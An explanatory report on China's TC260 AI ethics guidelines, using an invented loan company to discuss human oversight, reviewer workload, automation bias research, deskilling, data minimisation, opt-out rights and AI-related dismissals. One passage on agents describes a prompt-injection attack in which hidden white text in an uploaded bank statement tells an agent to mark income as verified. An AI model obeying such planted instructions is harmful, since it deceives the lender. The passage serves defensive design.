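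### Does social order come before the individual?

The hardest conflicts are between one person's interests and society's, and commentators disagree about what TC260 intended in these cases. SESEC sees national interest and social order as the top priority, whereas official coverage, such as Jiang and Shi's, stresses the guidelines' statement that AI should always serve "the common well-being of humanity".

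The official interpretation gives SESEC's reading some support, although the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking. Disruption of public order is second among the six harms, while harm to life, health and basic rights is fifth. Li's list of situations that call for human oversight also mentions national security and the public interest before personal and property safety. However, discrimination also comes before harm to life among the six harms, so they are probably not in order of importance.

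The principles suggest the opposite order. Human well-being is first and the right to life second, and none of the nine mentions the nation. The phrase "national interest" appears in SESEC's introduction to its translation, but not in the translated text. SESEC may have based its reading on a passage in the full guidelines, but the reading is not a convincing account of what TC260 chose to emphasise in its own explanation.

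The official coverage reports the stated aim accurately, but this does not refute SESEC. The "common" well-being of humanity is a collective good, and a government can restrict individuals in its name. One sentence of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes common human well-being the goal of AI development, and makes social security and respect for people's rights and interests preconditions. On that model, public order and individual rights both limit how anyone may pursue well-being. Superlatives in these documents are also limited evidence of priorities, since TC260's Framework 3.0 describes the innovative development of AI as the "first priority" (第一要务).

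SESEC's ranking fits China's binding rules better than it fits the guidelines. Article 4 of the interim measures on generative AI prohibits content that endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image, with no exception for content that would help the user. Suppose an AI news service has accurate information that a local bank is in trouble. Savers would want to know, and transparency favours publication, but the news could start a bank run, so the control of risks favours delay. The provider would have to consult the content rules and probably the regulator, and it could expect order to take priority under both.

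The loan company will rarely face such a choice. Its fairness check protects individual applicants and, in a small way, public order, because people who believe a lender treats them fairly have less reason to turn to illegal lenders.

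## Keeping people in charge of decisions

In its assessment, the loan company rated it highly likely that loan officers would follow the model's score without reading the file. The score would then determine lending decisions, even though people were still part of the process. The central aim of the guidelines is to prevent this. In Jiang and Shi's translation, they state that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans" and call for "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes.

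The official interpretation does not define these four words. In the loan company, judgment would mean that an officer forms a view of an application, and supervision would mean that someone monitors how the model performs over hundreds of applications. Intervention would mean overruling or stopping the model, and correction would mean fixing a refusal that has already been sent. A company can easily have one without another. For example, an officer who may overturn any refusal but sees only the score can intervene but has nothing to base a judgment on.

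*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the idea more exact with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons, so it fails if the company's manager decides that pensions count as income and the model still leaves them out. The second, "tracing", requires that the behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Naming the officer who confirmed a refusal does not meet this condition if that officer had no idea what the score meant.

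*2026网安周｜明确人机边界，别做“甩手掌柜”* (刘, 2026), a public education piece for China's cybersecurity week, offers a simpler test, which is to ask who answers for it if the AI gets it wrong. The piece advises against handing over a task if nobody could say afterwards that the decision was theirs. It also says people should make the choices about values, because an algorithm can compare ways of reaching a goal but can't settle whether the goal is worth pursuing. TC260 did not write the piece, but a small company could use the test without any training.

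### Which settings and which stages

TC260 and Li describe the sensitive settings differently. Li includes education, along with finance and healthcare. The official interpretation does not list education among its five settings, although "knowledge production" may cover part of it. A school that grades essays with AI would be wise to assume that the advice applies to it. The advice clearly applies to the loan company, which is in finance.

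Neither account lists the "key stages", so each company must identify its own. A reasonable rule is that a stage is key if a mistake there affects someone outside the company or is hard to undo. Under that rule, the loan company has at least four key stages: setting the score below which the model refuses an application, sending a refusal, installing a new version of the model, and passing a debt to collectors. Checking whether a form is complete is not a key stage, because the applicant can send the missing page.

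The cut-off score needs the most senior attention because a manager sets it once and it affects every later applicant, whereas an officer who reviews refusals can correct them only one at a time. Li reports in another column that China's financial regulators want a company's risk control committee to approve high-risk uses of AI. A firm of thirty people may have no such committee, but two managers could approve the cut-off and record their reasons.

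### What emergency intervention means

The official interpretation, in SESEC's translation, advises service providers to set up "emergency intervention mechanisms". It does not explain the term, but related texts give some idea of what it covers. The April draft also asked developers for a recall mechanism for incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert. TC260's first AI safety framework, from 2024, expected organisations in high-impact settings to be ready to switch to manual systems, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. On this reading, a company needs a person who can stop the application quickly, a way to carry on without it, and a procedure for repairing the damage.

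Suppose the loan company's link to its applicants' banks fails one morning, and the model reads every income as zero. The model normally refuses about 30 of every 100 requests, and chance alone would almost never raise that to 50. If 100 requests arrive in an hour, an alert set at 50 refusals would therefore reach the duty manager within the hour. The manager suspends automatic refusals, the loan officers take over new requests, and somebody reopens every refusal since the fault began and writes to the applicants.

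The duty manager must be able to do this without first persuading the engineers or the head of sales. If the website stays open at weekends, the manager needs a deputy then. The company should also rehearse the switch, because it might discover, for example, that the officers can't open an application until the model has scored it.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three ways for people to oversee an AI system. People "in the loop" approve each decision. People "on the loop" monitor the system and step in when something unusual happens. People "over the loop" set the system's objectives and review its overall performance. A company can also leave the decision entirely to people. The table gives an invented example of each arrangement.

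| Form of oversight | What people do | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human decision | Decide without a recommendation from the AI, which at most gathers documents | Rare decisions with severe and permanent effects, such as ending a patient's treatment | Expensive, and people have errors and prejudices of their own |
| Approval before each action | Confirm or reject each proposal before it takes effect | Serious decisions that can wait for minutes or hours, such as refusing a loan | Approval becomes a habit |
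| Monitoring with power to stop | Watch the system as it runs and halt it if necessary | Actions that cannot wait, such as blocking suspicious card payments | Attention fades, and some harm happens before anybody reacts |
| Review of samples | Check a share of finished decisions | Many small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as routine chat answers | Mistakes outside the sample stand |

Severity should usually weigh most, because TC260 puts life above all else. Reversibility comes next, because a company can rely on checking a decision afterwards only if it can still change it. Speed mostly rules out some forms of oversight. For example, nobody can approve each card payment while thousands of customers wait at the till. Some actions, such as a large transfer by an AI agent, are severe, permanent and too fast for a person to review. The company then has to set limits in advance, such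 as a maximum amount, or use something like the human checkpoints in Singapore's agent framework.

Other Chinese guidance also adjusts oversight to risk. TC260's Framework 3.0 grades risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The November guidance on robots, as People's Daily summarised it, calls for risk assessment and design graded by potential harm. Scale matters because an error in one answer out of a hundred is a nuisance in a tool for six employees but affects hundreds of people a day on a website with 50,000 daily users.

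For the loan company, having a person approve each refusal first seems best, since nobody needs a refusal within seconds. The company can reopen a wrongly refused application, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at twice the interest. The chat assistant answers too many questions for anyone to approve each reply, so the company can review samples and give an employee the power to switch it off.

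### How many reviewers does the company need?

Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests a day. Its model refuses 300 of them, 30 wrongly, and passes the other 700 to the loan officers. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each case and 7 hours a day on cases can handle 140 a day (420 minutes ÷ 3). Reviewing all 300 refusals would take 2.1 reviewers, so the company would need three, a tenth of its staff. All of these figures are assumptions.

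Two reviewers would leave 20 of the 300 daily refusals unread unless they cut the time spent on each from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 48 seconds. A manager who wanted to save a salary would find it hard to see the harm in losing 12 seconds, and could make the same argument again the following year.

The order in which reviewers see things may matter more than the time. Assume that they catch 80 per cent of the wrong refusals if they judge the application first, but only 40 per cent if they see the machine's answer first:

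| Per day | Reviewer judges first | Reviewer sees the machine's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the model | 30 | 30 |
| Caught by reviewers | 24 | 12 |
| Errors that stand | 6 | 18 |

The salaries are the same in both cases. Over 250 working days, the difference is 3,000 applicants.

Reviewers can't easily judge a request before they know the model's answer if their queue contains only refusals. The company would have to mix the 300 refusals with the other 700 requests and hide the score until the officer has recorded a view. At 3 minutes each, 1,000 requests need eight people, the same number as five loan officers for the 700 and three reviewers for the rest. The model would then provide a second opinion, and a colleague could review any request where its answer differed from the officer's. This arrangement would save less work than the company hoped for when it built the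 model.

Reviewers also overturn correct refusals. If they overturned 5 per cent of the 270 made each day, the company would lend daily to 13 or 14 people who will probably struggle to repay, so a review that approves more loans isn't necessarily kinder to applicants.

Checking only the doubtful cases would take fewer reviewers. Suppose the 100 refusals closest to the cut-off include 20 of the 30 wrong ones. A single reviewer could spend 4.2 minutes on each, judge it before seeing the machine's answer, and catch 16 of the 20. A team of three catches fewer when it sees the machine's answer first. However, the 10 wrong refusals further from the cut-off would stand unless the applicants complained. The plan also depends on the model's mistakes being near the cut-off. If the model doesn't count pensions, a retired teacher with a good income may score so badly that no reviewer sees the file.

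Reviewing a random sample of 30 refusals a day would take 90 minutes, but at the 80 per cent rate it would correct only two or three errors. The company could use a sample to notice that the model is getting worse, but could not rely on it to protect individual applicants.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The 80 and 40 per cent figures don't come from any experiment on lending. But researchers have repeatedly found that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. This tendency, called automation bias, was very strong in some experiments.

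One of these is a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures don't show how the radiologists did without suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

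*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Many companies build this obstacle into their software by letting people accept the AI's answer with one click but making them fill in a form to reject it. The loan company should require officers to give a written reason whether they accept or reject the AI's answer.

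Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Among the nine that found bias, the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much less of it. This is some reason for optimism about loan officers, who are experts doing their own jobs, although the radiologists were also experts doing theirs.

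People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with members of the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public, measured how often participants followed wrong advice from an AI and how often they rejected correct advice. Automation bias, meaning following the wrong advice, occurred at rates of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. These errors would matter most for staff who only monitor a system.

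*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's (2018) finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. A company that measures how its officers use the model in the first month after launch could therefore misjudge how they will use it in the second year.

The results conflict partly because the experiments differ in how good the advice was and how easily participants could check it. In the mammography study, a wrong suggestion looked as plausible as a right one. A loan officer can catch a model's error more easily if the file contains a payslip that plainly contradicts the model than if the officer can see only the data that the model used.

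### What a person adds to a good model

Even if reviewers resist automation bias, a person and a machine together may do worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and found that people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

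AI support has had mixed results in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92, so the doctors evidently failed to use much of the help it could have given.

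The most serious objection to the guidelines' central demand is that if the loan company's model became more accurate than its officers, routine human review could make decisions worse on average, and applicants would suffer. A defender of TC260 could reply that accuracy is only one reason for keeping people in charge. Somebody also has to be responsible for a refusal, and somebody has to decide how much risk of default to accept in return for giving more people a loan. That reply justifies having people control the cut-off and answer complaints, but it is a weaker justification for having a person confirm 140 refusals a day.

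The better reason to review individual cases is that an officer can find information the model doesn't have. The officer can telephone an applicant whose income dropped for two months and learn that she was on maternity leave. Reviewers who see only the data the model used are unlikely to improve much on a good model. A reviewer with a telephone and ten minutes for each doubtful case could do better than one with three minutes for every case, though the company would review fewer cases.

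### Do people lose their skills?

An officer who has spent three years only confirming scores may no longer be able to judge an application alone. This would weaken both ordinary reviews and the emergency plan, which depends on officers taking over when the model fails.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, even though the doctors were experienced.

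The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, not proof that AI erodes skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

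| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either direction. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, so the two studies do seem to disagree, although they counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian trial also provides limited evidence about beginners, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

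Timing is one possible explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. If timing is the reason, people may lose attention more than skill, and recover it with practice, but neither study tested this. There is also some evidence that AI can help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results later on among trainees who had learned with AI, but the study was retrospective and followed only six doctors.

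Spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from judging whether someone can repay a loan, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast a loan officer's skills would decline. Still, the precaution would take each officer only half an hour a day. They could decide ten requests without ever seeing a score, and the company could compare the quality of those decisions from year to year.

### Would better screens, training or authority help?

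Supporters of human oversight often reply that reviewers fail because employers give them poor tools, little training and no real power. Researchers have tested all three explanations, with mixed results.

There is fairly good evidence that better interfaces can reduce over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people used a simulated AI to help them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were given a suggestion with an explanation. This supports the loan company's plan to let officers judge first. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and officers under time pressure may well look for ways around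 them.

Explanations may still help with particular problems. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. An officer who learns that the model refuses older applicants more often has a specific reason to reopen a pensioner's file. Being told only that "income was the main factor" gives the officer much less to check.

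Training alone looks like a weak safeguard. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy, so a company can't treat a training certificate as evidence of effective review. Because every doctor in the trial had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. Loan officers would probably learn more from practicing on the model's actual mistakes, with feedback the same day, than from a general course, but that is also untested.

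Some evidence supports giving people authority and holding them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong the bias is and how long it lasts.

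How people oversee an AI system depends partly on what their employers hold them accountable for. If the loan company's officers have to explain every unpaid loan but never hear about creditworthy applicants who were turned away, they will learn to agree with the system's refusals, however the interface is designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that oversight is a problem of organisation before it is one of interface design. The company could count wrongful refusals alongside bad loans in an officer's annual review, and let officers overturn a refusal without a manager's signature.

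### Signs that the review is failing

Near-total agreement with the machine is the most obvious warning sign, but it has to be interpreted carefully. In the loan example, 10 per cent of the refusals are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 90 per cent of them. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors, and makes none of their own, agrees with 92 per cent of the refusals, while one who catches only 40 per cent of the errors agrees with 96 per cent. The reviewer with the 96 per cent rate misses three times as many errors as the one with 92 per cent, yet on a normal day a manager would see little difference between the two rates.

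If reviewers agreed with the model 99 per cent of the time, they would overturn only three refusals a day, and the manager should then investigate. The cause could be that the model had improved and was now wrong only once in a hundred refusals. The parole experiment measured automation bias by the rate of agreement, which is reasonable for comparing groups that see the same cases. In a company whose model and applicants keep changing, the rate means little unless somebody also knows how often the model is wrong.

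Very short review times are easier to interpret. An officer who confirms a refusal after 15 seconds has not read the six months of bank statements in the file. Some refusals need only 15 seconds, for example when the applicant is 16, so the company should compare the review time with the length of the file and record whether the officer opened the documents. It can also look for officers who give the same written reason in every case, or who stop overturning refusals towards the end of a shift.

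The most direct check is to slip test cases into the queue. The company could take old refusals it knows were wrong, change the names, and add five a day for ten days. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors would find about 40 of the 50, and reviewers who catch 40 per cent would find about 20, a difference far too large to be chance. The test would take about 15 minutes of the three reviewers' time each day, which they can spare. The company should tell them that it runs such tests, but not when.

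European lawyers have run into the difficulty of proving that automation bias influenced a decision, which also affects these tests. The EU's AI Act asks companies to make the people who oversee high-risk systems aware of this bias. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that its influence is hard to prove because people may disagree about what the right decision was, for example about what counts as fair in hiring. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

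The loan company has a similar problem, since it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can avoid much of this problem by building its test cases around factual errors, such as a pension the model left out or a debt belonging to another person with the same name. Any officer who reads the file can find these errors, and nobody will argue afterwards about whether the refusal was right.

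## What developers and service providers are asked to do

TC260's advice to developers is largely about engineering choices that affect what users can check months later. For example, a loan officer can spot a missing pension only if engineers designed the system to show in the file which income the model counted. The official interpretation has a single line for each role. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft is more detailed. *2026网安周｜读懂AI决策逻辑，莫让算法推荐“牵着走”* (2026), a public education piece from the state news site Guangming Online (光明网), quotes a sentence on developers from the final text.

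### The developer's tasks

The table follows the order of the work. The records and warning signs are suggestions from ordinary engineering practice.

| Task | Basis | A good record | How neglect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look beyond performance metrics | Official interpretation | A page written before training, with the main target, the other results that matter, and the values at which the company will postpone the launch | The launch report contains one figure, and bonuses depend on it |
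| Make privacy and fairness the default | April draft; similar wording in the final text | A list of default settings, with the reason for each and the person who may change it | Consent boxes already ticked; no fairness test since the launch |
| Log design decisions | April draft | Dated entries that include the options the team turned down | Every entry dates from the week before an audit |
| Keep results traceable | Official interpretation | For each application: model version, data used, score, officer's decision | Nobody can tell which version refused an applicant |
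| Prepare recalls | April draft | A list of where each version runs, and notes from a rehearsal | Engineers fix the model but leave its old decisions in place |
| Take extra care with agents and humanoid products | Li's account of the final text | A list of permissions and a log of every action | The agent logs in with an employee's password |

The least familiar of these recommendations is not to focus "solely" on metrics, in SESEC's translation of TC260's text. The word "solely" means a company may keep its targets as long as it looks at other results too. 光明网 observes that video platforms optimise for viewing time and online shops for orders, and argues that whoever picks such a target also decides what counts as a good result.

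Suppose the loan company judges its scoring model only by the share of borrowers who default. Out of 1,000 applicants, a strict version approves 500, of whom 15 default (3 per cent). A more generous version approves the same 500 plus another 150, and 26 default (4 per cent). The generous version has a higher default rate, but it lends to 139 more people who repay. If a repaid loan earns 600 yuan and a default costs 6,000, the generous version also makes more money, 218,400 yuan against 201,000. Profit alone would also be a poor target, because a borrower who pays late fees for months may be very profitable.

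Under the final text, as quoted by 光明网, developers should build control, fairness, privacy and equal opportunity into the whole process, from the choice of data and goals to maintenance. For privacy, this could mean that the company keeps chat transcripts out of its training data unless the applicant agrees. Default settings also affect fairness. When the income field is empty, the software can either count the income as zero or send the file to an officer. Counting it as zero is easier to program, but it would turn away a retired teacher because the form had no box for her pension.

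### Logs, traces and recalls

The company needs both a design log, which records why it built the model as it did, and a trace, which lets someone reconstruct a single decision. A useful log entry might record that the team left out applicants' home districts, that accuracy fell slightly, and that the manager accepted this because district had become a substitute for age. Without the entry, a new engineer could put the districts back a year later, believing the change improved the model.

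The company can easily test the traces by picking ten refusals from last year and trying to reproduce the scores. This works for the scoring model but not for the chat assistant, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For the assistant, the company has to keep the conversation, the documents the assistant used and the model version. The supplier may replace the model without notice, so the contract should require it to announce new versions.

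Traces also create a privacy problem because they are a second collection of financial data. The company can reduce this problem by storing the values the model used instead of whole bank statements, restricting access, and setting a deletion date.

Under the April draft's recall mechanism, recalling a loan model means withdrawing the faulty version and deciding the affected cases again, because its decisions have already affected people. Suppose the model ignored pensions from 1 March to 14 April and refused 300 people on each of those 45 days. If the traces show that 12 refusals a day involved a pension, the company has 540 files to reopen, which takes one reviewer about 13 days at ten minutes each. Without traces, it would have to reopen all 13,500 refusals, which would take 321 days, so it probably wouldn't do it.

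If the company has also sold the model to a bank, it needs to know which version the bank runs and whom to call there. The bank has the applicants' addresses, so the two firms should agree beforehand on which of them will write to the applicants.

### Agents and humanoid products

Li reports that developers should take precautions when designing agentic and humanoid AI. The official interpretation mentions neither, but its advice to "exercise extreme caution" may refer to them. "Humanoid" could mean chatbots with human-like personalities as well as robots. A company that makes a talking companion would be prudent to assume it includes both.

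TC260 explains part of the concern in the preface to its Framework 3.0. It writes that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that risks are spreading from networks into the physical world. The framework is a better starting point for engineers than the ethics guidelines because it has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

If the loan company turned its assistant into an agent that collects bank statements and fills in applications, the main precaution would be to limit what the agent can do. It would be allowed to read statements but not alter them, and to prepare an application but not submit it until the applicant had confirmed the figures. The agent would also need its own account, because if it used an employee's password, no one could tell from the log whether the employee or the agent had changed a figure.

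Engineers should also test the agent with hostile documents. An applicant could upload a statement with white text on a white background that tells the agent to mark the income as verified. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent might follow it. The safest remedy is not to let the agent verify income.

For robots, the company also has to consider the November guidelines that 温 reported, which require that people be able to pause or stop the machine. A robot that greets bank customers, for example, needs a stop button they can reach, and someone should test it with a child standing in the way of the arm.

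### Collecting less data

Most of the service provider's work begins when the application becomes available to the public. Besides the measures in the official interpretation, this work includes avoiding unfair pricing, which SESEC's notice lists among the issues the guidelines address.

Companies often say that their model needs all the data they collect, and they can usually test this claim. The loan company asks for six months of bank statements, and an engineer could train a second version of the model on three. Suppose the two versions disagree about only 8 of 1,000 past borrowers, and the six-month version is right about 5 of them. The extra three months of statements then produce a net gain of two correct decisions per thousand, but they also show the company everybody's rent, medical bills and gifts to relatives for that period. Managers could still decide to ask for six months, but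 they would have to write down why.

A good record lists each piece of information with its purpose and deletion date. Signs of neglect include half the entries giving a purpose such as "improving our services", or an app requesting access to the address book before the applicant has typed a name.

### The right to refuse AI

According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the April draft called on providers to give users clear ways to refuse AI or stop using it. The official interpretation of the final version keeps this as a guarantee of "the right to opt out". TC260's 2021 guide made a similar recommendation. According to Freshfields, it recommended alternatives without AI for users who simply prefer them or for whom AI is unsuitable, for example because of a physical disability, as well as easy-to-reach complaint channels.

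The advice seems broader than the legal right to refuse a purely automated decision, which covers only decisions with a major effect. Under the advice, an applicant just asking about a missing document could also choose to talk to a person instead of the chat assistant.

The right to refuse AI is of little use if refusing means a long wait or a worse interest rate. When the model answers a loan application in ten minutes and a person takes three weeks, an applicant with a hospital bill to pay will choose the model. The company should offer the same interest rate on both routes and publish how long each takes. The officer who decides the case must not see the model's score, or AI will still influence a decision the applicant wanted a person to make. Someone who gives up on the assistant halfway through should be able to continue with a person without entering everything again.

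Some uses, such as the automated fraud check, can't sensibly be optional, because fraudsters would be the first to opt out. The company should say openly which checks apply to everybody, and have a person review the result when an applicant disputes it.

A month without refusals could mean that applicants like the software or that they can't find the button. The company can check by asking five people who have never seen the website to try to reach a person. If three are still searching after two minutes, the button is in the wrong place.

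### Minors, older people and people with disabilities

The loan company does not lend to minors, but a 15-year-old with his mother's phone can still talk to its assistant. The assistant should stop asking for personal details once a user gives an age below 18, and the company should delete any it has already collected. An age typed into a form is weak proof, so the company has to use the identity check before a loan to find any minors the assistant missed.

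Identity checks can exclude people who would have no trouble repaying a loan. Many apps ask the user to blink or turn their head in front of the camera, which someone with facial paralysis may be unable to do. An older applicant may fail three times because the instructions disappear too quickly. The company should count how many people give up at each step, by age group where it has the data, and offer a video call or a visit to a partner bank's branch as an alternative to the camera check.

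The best record of accessibility is notes from tests with real users, such as a blind applicant who tried the form with a screen reader. A statement that the website "supports accessibility" is much less useful. If relatives regularly call on behalf of older applicants, the form is probably too hard for those applicants.

### Prices and recommendation feeds

Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, and neither SESEC's notice nor the official interpretation suggests that this is unfair in itself. The problem is software that raises the price for reasons unrelated to risk. Chinese consumers call one version of this 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". A lender could similarly charge more to people who apply at two in the morning, assuming they are desperate and won't compare offers.

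The company can test for this by submitting the same invented loan application twice and changing only one detail, such as the phone model, the time of day or whether the applicant has borrowed before. If a detail that does not predict repayment changes the interest rate, someone has to explain why. Time of day may be a difficult case, because it could slightly predict default and also identify people in distress. If a manager has to approve a list of the factors allowed to affect the rate, the company at least has to decide whether to use such details.

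The World Internet Conference's account of the advice on information cocoons includes no method for avoiding them. A news app could let readers see and delete the interests it has inferred, reserve perhaps one item in ten for other subjects, and check every month how many topics a typical reader saw. Viewing time alone would not show that a reader who once followed eight topics now sees two.

Changing a feed may not change people's minds. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, they found no significant effect on polarisation, although these users spent much less time on the platforms. Three months is short, and Chinese short-video feeds are a different product. Still, a provider should not assume that making a feed look more varied has solved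 the problem.

### Five sensitive settings

The official interpretation gives no separate advice for each of its five sensitive settings, so the precautions below are invented examples.

| Setting | Possible precaution |
|---|---|
| Life and health | A symptom checker gives the emergency number before it asks anyone with chest pain another question |
| Social governance | In a city that sorts residents' complaints with AI, an official reads a share of those it ranked last |
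| Information and news | Each AI summary links to the articles behind it |
| Knowledge production | A research assistant checks that every paper it cites exists |
| Finance | An investment app shows the largest plausible loss before the customer accepts a suggestion |

### Did the clause on jobs survive?

The April draft had a clause against building applications mainly to replace human workers, but it is uncertain whether the final text keeps it. The official interpretation, SESEC's notice, Li's column and the World Internet Conference's reports do not mention the clause.

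None of the final version's six harms or nine principles concerns employment, but this is weaker evidence that the employment clause was dropped than it seems. The April draft contained the clause, yet none of the five risks and six principles in its summary concerned employment either. Fan Kefeng's remarks at the release show that the drafters still had jobs in mind, but they could have dropped the clause anyway.

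On 23 October 2026, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a more authoritative policy on AI and employment, a set of opinions that English-language media again call "guidelines". According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the opinions give priority to AI in dangerous work and in sectors that lack workers, and call for careful control of its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. 朱 (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好*, a commentary for a news site in Hunan, adds that reviewers of AI projects that could cause large job losses are to assess the effect on employment as well. The government also encourages companies to set up an "unemployment buffer period", presumably to give staff time to retrain or find other work.

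### Dismissals in Beijing and Hangzhou

Workers who lose their jobs to AI can already rely on labour law. CoinGeek (2026), a news site that mainly covers digital currencies, links the guidelines to Chinese rulings against unlawful dismissals and unfair changes to people's jobs. The two best-known cases came before the final guidelines and do not depend on them.

Beijing's labour authorities published the earlier case in December 2025. An employee surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection with AI, closed Liu's department and ended the contract in late 2024. It relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal if a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. An arbitration panel, which is usually the first body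 to hear a Chinese labour dispute, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI for business reasons and could not pass the risk on to an employee.

In the Hangzhou case, which the city's Intermediate People's Court published in late April 2026, an employee surnamed Zhou checked language models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month. The employer decided that AI could do much of this work and offered Zhou another post at 15,000 yuan. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract. The court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. It found that replacement by AI was not a business downturn and did not make the contract impossible to perform, and that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

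Neither case forbids companies from automating work. Article 41 of the same law allows collective redundancies after major technological innovation if the employer still needs to cut jobs after changing people's contracts. It applies when an employer cuts at least 20 jobs or a tenth of its staff. The loan company has about thirty employees, so the article would apply if it dismissed three. The company would then have to explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities.

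Dismissing someone unlawfully is expensive. A loan officer who has worked for six years and earns 10,000 yuan a month would receive 60,000 yuan in severance pay after a lawful redundancy. After an unlawful dismissal, the officer would receive 120,000 yuan or could demand the job back. Published cases guide Chinese judges but usually don't bind them. China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has since issued guidelines on AI, which a company's lawyer should read before relying on two cases from two cities.

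### Should developers avoid replacing people?

In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, the economist Cai Fang (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues for something very like the April clause. Cai accepts that AI can create jobs, but warns that the new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and arrive later. In Cai's view, the outcome depends on what developers are trying to do. Cai argues that using less labour is only one way to raise productivity, and that productivity is not the only purpose of innovation, so the law and public policy should steer developers away from aiming to replace workers.

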